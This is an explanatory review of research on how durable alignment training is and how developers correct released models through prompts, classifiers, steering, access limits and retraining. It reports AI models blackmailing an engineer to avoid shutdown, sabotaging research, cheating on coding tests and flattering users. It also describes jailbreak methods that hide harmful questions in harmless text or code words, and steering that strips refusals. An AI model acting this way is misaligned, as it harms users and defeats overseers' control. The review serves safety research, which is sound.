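A good score straight after training is a poor guide to how long the behaviour will last. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, showed this with subjects unrelated to safety. In one experiment they taught small models about music, then fine-tuned them on chemistry. They measured the loss on music before (L₁) and after (L₂) the chemistry training, so L₂ − L₁ is the amount forgotten.

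Some of the models had already seen part or all of the music data during pretraining. Every model then trained on music until it stopped improving. L₁ ended up nearly the same for all of them, but L₂ was lower for the models that had seen more music in pretraining. When the researchers fixed the total amount of music data, dividing it between pretraining and the later stage gave the best compromise. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a related result, that repeating general text during later training did not make up for a lack of early exposure to a subject.

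Minder and colleagues ran a similar test on conduct by training their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models did worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, but those with comments throughout pretraining still did better than the others. Refusals were more fragile. Plain harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and between 20% and 60% of the time after it, and early comments gave no clear protection.

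Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought that rate back to about 2% for every model. A developer can easily do this in its own updates, but people who download an open-weight model may not have the examples.

The team also removed the direction in the models' activations that controls refusal. All the models became easy to attack, and those with comments lost the most protection. The models with early comments still did better on the dilemmas. Early training seems to have given them preferences that don't depend on refusal, but a model that prefers the safer answer in a dilemma can still give someone dangerous instructions.

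### Documents about AI before reinforcement learning

None of these experiments included the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve reasoning. OpenAI added it in a study with a model similar to its o4-mini. The researchers trained two copies of a pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, one on documents about well-behaved AI systems and the other on documents about misbehaving ones. A third copy received no documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

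On Tice and colleagues' own two-option questions, the model with good documents finished first and the one with bad documents last, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much higher. During reinforcement learning, the score of the model with good documents stayed level or slipped slightly, while that of the model with bad documents rose and then fell.

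The chat tests covered deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic, blackmail, compliance with OpenAI's own rules and several other kinds of conduct. Models trained on either set of documents did at least as well as models trained on neither, and on most tests the two sets gave similar results. The good documents gave a better result on blackmail, and the bad ones on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the story behaved well or badly.

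In the agentic tests, each model carried out tasks, some of which gave it a chance to break rules secretly, while others were coding problems it could pass only by cheating. The model trained on good documents did best on a few tests and worst on another, and the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The documents' effect survived the same reinforcement learning on questions close to the documents, so this result does not prove that reinforcement learning erased it. The larger problem seems to be that the effect never reliably extended to agentic tasks. More durable training would not fix that, but documents about AI agents using real tools might.

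OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may have needed to come earlier. Such documents could also make a model better at recognising when it is being tested, which would make an improvement in the chat tests less reassuring.

### Knowing a rule without following it

Baines and colleagues saw a similar gap between what a model said and what it did. They trained a model with 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about the charter in their invented trading world. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and picking the cheapest crew led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

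The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before, so an evaluator who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even with no contradictory examples. In a test on another model, with 26 billion weights, documents about the charter raised charter-following choices by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only eight after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

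This may not happen in every developer's pipeline. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods may differ from those of leading companies. They cite Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude as an example of effects that persisted through reinforcement learning.

### A lead that vanished after 5,000 examples

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach a model compassion for animals, which ordinary safety training rarely addresses. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents. The documents depicted institutions benefiting from attention to animal welfare and claimed that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other species. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

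The researchers tested both models with ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about situations involving animals, such as farming and wildlife management. A language model graded the answers on up to 13 criteria. Both models then received ordinary instruction training with no special animal content.

| Later training | Documents | Questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
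| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

Most of the document-trained model's lead disappeared in the first 2,500 examples. The rest disappeared because the other model gained ten points from training unrelated to animals. ANIMA scores apparently depend partly on how well a model answers questions in general, not only on its compassion.

The initial comparison was also uneven, because the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents and the second from only 0.19 million tokens of answers. The large early lead may be due as much to the amount of text as to its form. Since both models had received some training in compassion, equal scores at the end don't prove that the documents had no lasting effect. In a separate experiment, a model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for people than one trained on documents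 about urban density, and the difference was still significant after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why the results differ

The table sets these experiments beside the one by Tice and colleagues, whose post-training was much longer than Brazilek and Tidmarsh's.

| Study | Weights | Safety text | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, then 270,000 preference pairs | A large difference on two-option questions |
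| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion | About 2.7 billion tokens | Fine-tuning, then 60,000 chemistry examples | A lead in the dilemmas, but no clear protection against harmful requests |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | About 340 million tokens | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning | A difference on two-option questions, none on average in agentic tasks |
| Baines and colleagues | 110 billion | 190 million tokens | 8,192 examples, 2% of them contradictory | Knowledge of the charter, but few choices that followed it |
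| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion | About 5 million tokens | 5,000 ordinary examples | No significant lead on ANIMA |

Model size explains little of this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model was slightly larger than Tice and colleagues', and the largest model whose size is known stopped following its charter after 164 contradictory examples.

The amount of later training can't be the main explanation either. Tice and colleagues' models were fine-tuned on about four billion tokens and kept much of the effect, while 5,000 examples were enough to erase the lead on ANIMA. The amount of safety text is a better candidate, since Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as much. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a theory by Ji and colleagues that would fit this explanation, because it predicts that fine-tuning most easily erodes behaviour learned from small datasets. The theory also predicts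 that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest a different reason. They added their documents after the model had learned to be an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before. This may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also ran an experiment in which they trained a base model on the documents first, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion scores.

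How well the effect lasts also depends on whether later training is consistent with the earlier data. Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning included 150,000 safety examples, which were broadly consistent with their documents. OpenAI's fine-tuning included none, and Baines and colleagues deliberately added examples that contradicted the earlier data. A small amount of contradictory data weakened the earlier data's effect more than a large amount of unrelated data did.

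The strongest evidence that the effect lasts comes from questions with a fixed set of answers, often about situations close to those in the training text. The effects were weaker or less consistent when a model had to carry out a task. This is a particular concern for flattery, because a model trained on documents about candour might still say that it values honesty while praising a bad poem. The developer would have to test it on bad poems after the last stage of training to find out whether the documents had worked.

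## What can be corrected after release without changing the weights?

Tests before release miss some faults that users then encounter first. Training the model to remove a fault takes time, but meanwhile the developer can reword the model's instructions, block some of its answers, alter its activations while it runs, restrict access to it or bring back an older version. These measures don't change the released model's weights, so it keeps everything it learned in training.

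### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

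OpenAI gave no figures for how much the new prompt helped. It started the rollback the next day, so it evidently didn't think the prompt was enough.

The flattery came from training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Rollback removed the flattery by discarding the whole update, including work on memory and fresher data, but it did not address the cause in training. A later model trained with the same mix of rewards would probably flatter people again. Rollback would also do little about dangerous biological knowledge if the older versions contained nearly as much of it.

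OpenAI could have caught the problem sooner. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. It has since said that it will add such a test and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

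### Changing the system prompt

Adding a system prompt s changes the probability of an answer y to a question q from p(y | q) to p(y | s, q) without changing the weights. The prompt therefore works by drawing on what the model has already learned. Telling a model to be frank can help if it has learned what frank criticism looks like. An instruction not to discuss viruses doesn't remove what the model has learned about them, and a user can add text that works against the instruction.

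A few lines of prompt can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour, as shown by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, told users that the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and afterwards published its system prompts, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*.

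A worse incident began on 7 July, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, when xAI updated code that feeds into the Grok account and brought back a set of old instructions. Over the next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), engineers removed instructions in a series of experiments to find out which ones had caused the behaviour. They concluded that Grok had echoed hate speech already in the thread because it was told to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, to reply like a human, and not to worry about offending politically correct people. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

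That may not be the full explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that a few days earlier, xAI had also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The company deleted that line after the incident. A specialist who spoke to Engadget doubted that the line was the main cause, and would have tried to prevent hateful answers in post-training instead of with a simple prompt.

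In all these cases the fault came at least partly from the prompt, and xAI could fix it by removing text. Removing text is the easiest kind of prompt correction, and it is weak evidence of whether a prompt can overcome something a model learned in training. Grok 4, which xAI released the same month, is a better test. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found posts about the earlier incident and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on an issue, it sometimes looked up Musk's first. On 15 July, xAI added instructions for the model to reason independently and to distrust outside sources about its identity. Willison (2025), a programmer who tracked the changes, notes that xAI later had to extend the second instruction with the words "even when asked". Prompt fixes like these tend to cover the cases that people have already complained about.

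Musk blamed the training data for what he saw as Grok's left-wing bias. In June 2025 he wrote that there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". He proposed having Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retraining on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). Babuschkin had made a narrower complaint in December 2024, quoted in the newsletter Musk Watch. He said that xAI was struggling to filter biased ChatGPT answers out of its training data, and that these were the main reason for Grok's remaining bias. Neither man reported testing what prompts can do.

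The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, FlowingData reports. The updates included new prompts, but xAI may have changed other things too. If xAI was trying to move Grok's politics in one direction, its updates had a large effect but were hard to control.

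In 2026, OpenAI used a prompt as a substitute for a proper repair. After the release of GPT-5.1, its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate nearly 80 times that in other responses. OpenAI found that the reward designed for the personality scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit then spread to conversations without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI fine-tuned on answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning.

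OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit. OpenAI therefore gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and also rules out all other animals and creatures unless they are clearly relevant, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports. The instruction was much cruder than the problem required, but OpenAI could use it immediately, while the fix in training had to wait for a later model.

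Flattery would be harder to stop with a prompt. Goblins are easy to name in an instruction, but an instruction against flattery has to rely on the model's judgement of how much praise, for example, a poem deserves.

### Blocking exchanges with classifiers

A safeguard classifier can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. This works well for dangerous biology, where the developer would rather give no answer than a harmful one.

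Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks users' prompts and another checks the model's answer as it is generated. The developers write a "constitution", a description of the content to allow and to block, and language models use it to generate training examples for the classifiers. If a new threat emerges, the developers can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

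The system increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of the exchanges on Anthropic's live service, or about one in 260. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce both and to close a gap that attackers had found. Some attackers scattered a harmful question through harmless text, or had the model answer in code words, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous by itself.

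These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This made code words easier to spot but took about 50% more compute than the earlier pair. To reduce the compute, they added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange first and passes about 10% of them to the larger one for a decision. The smaller classifier never refuses anything itself, so many false alarms are tolerable. It uses about a third as much compute as the larger one, so the average exchange takes 1/3 + 1/10,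 or about 43%, of the compute the larger one would use alone.

The last version begins with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the main model has already computed. The probe estimates the probability of harm as σ(w · ψ + b), where ψ is the list of activations at a given token, the weights w and the number b are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A single odd token could set off a false alarm, so in training the researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of tokens. Suspicious exchanges then go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier.

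Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, an attack counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk attacks per million queries | Computing cost, relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 (13 in all) | 1 |
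| Exchange classifier | 8.9 (2 in all) | About 1.5 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 8.8 (5 in all) | About 0.3 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Lowest of the four | Under 0.04 |

The evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Testers found two attacks on the exchange classifier. At the first system's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could easily be luck. The questions and the payment scheme also changed between tests. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal method, meaning one that made the final system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model, but this doesn't rule out attacks that get less complete answers. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal methods against the version without probes, though they needed considerable effort and automated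 tools.

The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in live traffic. Some of those were presumably real attempts to get weapons information, so the rate of false refusals should be lower. If the first system in the table increased computation by 23%, as the 2025 version did, the final system would increase it by about 1%.

Anyone who gets past the classifier can still get any information the model contains. A classifier for flattery would be more useful for raising an alarm than for blocking responses. OpenAI didn't have one, and relied on user feedback and its own impressions over a weekend.

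### Steering the activations

To build a steering vector against flattery, a developer collects prompts that each have two possible answers, one flattering and one candid. It runs the model on both and records the activations at one layer, h⁺ for the flattering answer and h⁻ for the candid one. The vector is the average difference over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

While the model answers a user, the developer adds a scaled copy of the vector to the activations x at that layer:

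x′ = x + αv

A negative α pushes the model away from flattery, and the further α is below zero, the stronger the push. In a typical model with seven billion weights, v is a list of about 4,000 numbers, so it takes up almost no space. The developer can switch it off at any time. Anthropic publicly demonstrated a related technique with Golden Gate Claude. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how Anthropic found and amplified the activations that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the model worked the bridge into everything, including love stories.

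The difficulty with steering is choosing a strength that changes the unwanted behaviour without making the model worse at everything else. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studied this in four models with seven or eight billion weights and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three general tests by more than a fixed limit. To be cautious, he applied the limit to the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the average. He then tested the chosen settings on questions he had not used to choose them.

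The changes in behaviour carried over very well to the new questions, but general ability was protected less reliably. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings passed on both behaviour and ability. This rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five.

Some of the failures at the one-point limit may be due more to the small size of the tests than to damage to the model. Suppose steering changes 6% of the answers on a test of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. Average accuracy stays the same, but the standard error of the change is √(0.06/1500), or about 0.6 points, so the lower end of a 95% interval is about 1.2 points below zero. This setting would fail even though it did no overall harm. A developer that needs such a strict limit will need far more test questions.

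Steering with random vectors of the same length, or with vectors made after shuffling the labels on the answers, had much less effect, so the original vectors did capture something about the behaviours. But settings that passed the three general tests sometimes made the models worse at things those tests didn't cover. Raj also measured how steering one behaviour changed the others, and found that the angle between two vectors predicted these changes only modestly, so a developer has to test for side effects and can't work them out from the geometry.

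These tests, like many of the tests of synthetic documents, mostly used questions with two options. The effects carried over unevenly when the models wrote freely. For example, a model steered away from flattery might choose the candid answer from a pair but still overpraise a bad haiku in its own words.

The effects on safety are more worrying. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. In one example, steering a model towards "self-awareness", which has no obvious connection with refusing, gave an attack success rate of 42%. Adding simple adversarial prompts raised it to 80%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also produce the broad misbehaviour that earlier studies found after narrow fine-tuning, though it cites other work in which the effects stayed within one subject. A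 company that corrected flattery with a steering vector would therefore have to repeat its tests on harmful requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) argues that developers can isolate and reduce this loss of safety. The experiment with 4chan text suggests that a model's training data also affects how well it tolerates steering.

Neither OpenAI nor xAI reported using steering in any of the incidents above. Goedecke gives a plausible reason in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*. A prompt can more easily do most of what simple steering does, and a company with access to the weights can train the model instead. Steering seems most useful for habits that a prompt can't change.

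### Limiting access and withdrawing a model

If a developer can't correct a behaviour quickly, it can still reduce how many people encounter the behaviour or how much damage it does. O'Brien and colleagues set out this idea early, in *Deployment corrections* (2023). Besides bans, request caps and shutdown, they listed limits on what a model can do and what people can use it for. For example, the developer could reduce how much text the model can take into account, reset long sessions, block web browsing, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model. It could also keep a list of approved users, such as emergency services, who retain access when everyone else loses it.

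These limits can be useful against dangerous biology even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Without tools, a model can explain a procedure but can't order materials or run design software. The limits do less to reduce flattery, with the possible exception of limits on ChatGPT's memory, which carries information between conversations. OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect, so switching it off might have helped some users.

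A hard limit is also more dependable than an instruction. xAI's prompt told Grok 4 to avoid searching the web when users asked about its identity, but the model could still have done so. Removing the search tool for those questions would have made searching impossible, though xAI would have needed a reliable way to recognise the questions.

Shutdown is easiest for a product that few people depend on. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been out long enough for other businesses to build on it. They worry that companies will hesitate more once a shutdown would break their customers' products or send those customers to a competitor. To make the decision easier, they recommend settling in advance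 what should trigger a shutdown.

Companies have since used several of these measures, whether or not they took them from this framework. Anthropic's classifiers are a more developed form of the output filtering that the framework describes. xAI paused Grok's replies in July 2025, and in January 2026 it limited image generation to paying users after people had used it to make sexual deepfakes. OpenAI and xAI both published accounts of what had gone wrong, similar to the post-incident review that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Evidence of advance planning is harder to find. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes people reaching a judgement over a weekend and mentions no threshold agreed beforehand.

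The framework also doesn't list changes to the system prompt, and it mentions going back to an earlier model only in passing, though OpenAI relied on both. O'Brien and colleagues were thinking about catastrophic dangers, for which cutting off access makes sense. Most documented incidents have instead been behaviour problems in popular products that companies wanted to keep running.

### Why these corrections don't bind people who download a model

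A file of weights needs another program to load it, put together the text that the model reads and carry out the calculations. The same program adds the system prompt, consults any classifier and applies any steering vector. The developer controls the program on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights chooses their own program and can leave out all three controls. They also have no account to suspend, and they can go on using a version that the developer has withdrawn.

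A developer can lose control of a prompt even while it controls the weights. Codex stores its instructions in a file on the user's computer, and OpenAI published a command that starts the program without the lines about goblins. The command was a harmless joke, but a developer that wants to prevent users from removing an instruction has to keep it on its own servers.

The developer of an open-weight model could build a steering vector into the model file, since adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a constant in that layer. This would change the weights, and it would not be very secure, because anyone who worked out the vector could subtract it.

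People who download a model can also use steering for their own purposes. DwarfStar 4, a program for running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a personal computer, has steering built in. Its developer and others have pointed out that steering can remove a model's refusals, which a prompt often can't do, according to Goedecke. The developer added that steering can damage the model's abilities less than editing the weights, because the user can apply the steering vector only when the model would otherwise refuse.

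## How well does further training fix a fault found after release?

Prompts, classifiers and steering vectors work only while they are applied. Further training puts the correction into the weights, so every copy of the retrained model includes it. The developer trains a copy of the released model to behave better, then serves that copy instead of the original.

Most of the evidence on how well further training fixes faults comes from training before release, or from small open models that researchers trained as experiments. It also applies after release because the procedure is the same. After release, the developer also has real complaints to work from.

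### From a complaint to a new version

The developer first collects more failures, because one overpraised poem doesn't show whether the model flatters poets or everybody. Anthropic points out that fixed sets of test prompts are too small to catch rare failures, while algorithms that optimise a prompt tend to find odd wordings that no user would type. Its alternative, abstractive red-teaming, searches for categories of ordinary requests that often lead the model to break a rule. For flattery, one such category might be requests in which users share a poem they have written for a wedding.

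Next, the developer needs better answers to these requests. People can write them, but the model can often produce them itself if it gets an extra instruction, such as to be frank about weaknesses. The developer deletes the instruction before training, so the model learns to answer that way without it.

Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to lower −Σ log p(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), where x is the request and a₁, a₂, … are the tokens of the good answer. The sum leaves out the request's tokens because the model should learn to answer the request, not to write it. For a small repair, the developer may train only an adapter and then merge it into the weights. The developer can also use reinforcement learning in place of supervised fine-tuning.

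The developer then tests the new version for the original fault and for anything the training may have broken. The second check matters because further training can introduce faults, as it did when OpenAI updated the already released GPT-4o and made it flatter users. If the tests go well, the developer switches its servers to the new weights and keeps the old ones in case it has to go back.

### Why Claude blackmailed engineers

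In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies acted as agents in a fictional firm. Some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues looked for the cause of this behaviour in the Claude 4 models and tried to remove it.

They considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills had caused it as a side effect, or safety training had never covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The third seemed most likely, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, whereas in the blackmail tests the model sent emails on its own.

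The model also misbehaved much more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had shaped a character called Claude more than the model's general idea of how an AI acts. Misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model with no special preparation. But those runs used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether training for other skills could have caused the fault.

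### Advice that worked better than practice tests

The team first tried to repair the fault by training on cases like the test. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers with an instruction to weigh ethical obligations, and removed the instruction before training. The AI behaved well in these transcripts too, but was more likely to explain why.

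The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good actions | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, good actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
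| The same, with more cases | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model takes no action. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The assistant won't pick a threshold, but it discusses which measures would be easy to reverse and who ought to decide. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about cases like the test.

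The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude's last step in producing it was to rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate was 19%, only slightly better than with no further training. Li and colleagues also got better results from a spec that gave reasons than from rules alone.

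The two repairs looked equally good on the original tests but not on a separate automated audit that covered many other kinds of misconduct. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct there, while the model trained on advice did best of all those compared. Anthropic had also used cases like the test in training Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. (The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

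The advice data was not wholly independent of the fault, though, because its topics came from a short description of the worrying behaviour, an AI willing to take extreme steps for its own interests. The result shows that a repair can carry over from giving advice to taking action, but the developer still had to know roughly what was wrong.

### Changing what the model expects of an AI

If the model was falling back on behaviour learned in pretraining, training on synthetic documents might improve that behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, then gave them brief chat training. Training on a large set that emphasised the stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models had much less safety training than the finished Claude Sonnet 4, so the rates aren't comparable with those in the table.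 Adding more text kept helping, up to about 350 million tokens.

Few of the stories related to blackmail. Many narrated an AI's thoughts as it stayed calm in a difficult conversation or dealt sensibly with criticism. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Tice and colleagues had found that general stories about kind AI characters helped little. The narrated reasoning may explain the difference, but Kutasov and colleagues say any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

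The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The documents are also less convenient for repairing a released model, because the developer has to return to the base model and repeat post-training.

After later reinforcement learning, the models that started with the documents still did better on the blackmail tests, the questions about the constitution and the audit. This is a better result than Baines and colleagues got with their invented charter, but Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. A long run on coding tasks would have been a harder test of whether the benefit lasts.

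The team also changed the reinforcement learning by adding descriptions of irrelevant tools to ordinary chat tasks and varying the system prompts. Misconduct on the blackmail tests then fell slightly faster. A model trained to behave well only in plain chats may treat the presence of tools as a different situation, and even this superficial variety seems to help.

### Rewarding good traits in general

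A developer could also try to improve a model's overall conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write realistic conversations that tested each trait in twelve fields. In one conversation, a user about to publish a blog post asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier really exists. To earn a high reward, the model has to withdraw the claim plainly and offer only claims the user can check.

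These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A second model had the same amount of training on ordinary tasks only. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, which included one for sycophancy, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

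Some of the gains extended well beyond the subjects used in training. A model whose special training conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The gains depended on which behaviour was rewarded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement.

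The training also made the model more cautious, raising its refusal rate on everyday requests from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only the questions that both models answered. On 16 tests built from real ChatGPT traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, which may be closer to what users would notice than the overall figure of 9.1.

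OpenAI's data and training tasks aren't public. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) made their own and reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. The effects on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

The OpenAI researchers also tried to undo the training by fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice. The table shows how far its scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, beside those of a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning.

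| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait training did little to stop the model from learning to give bad medical advice, but it did much more to stop the damage from spreading to other behaviour. This comparison can't show that the traits were responsible, because any long run of reinforcement learning might make a model's habits harder to change. For prompts, there is a fairer comparison with a model given ordinary reinforcement learning. When a prompt told both models to act as a bad medical adviser, the trait-trained model's average score fell from 0.46 to 0.34, while the other model's fell from 0.40 to 0.14.

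Anthropic's experience has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results, because a model can improve on average over 53 tests and still behave as badly as before in many situations, some of which users will find after release.

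### Repairs by AI agents

Much of the work in repairing a fault is trying one dataset after another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. (This is not the Chen who led Anthropic's filtering study.) The agents worked on ten faults in open models with up to seven billion weights, taking one fault at a time with five agents in parallel. They proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and learned from each other's scores.

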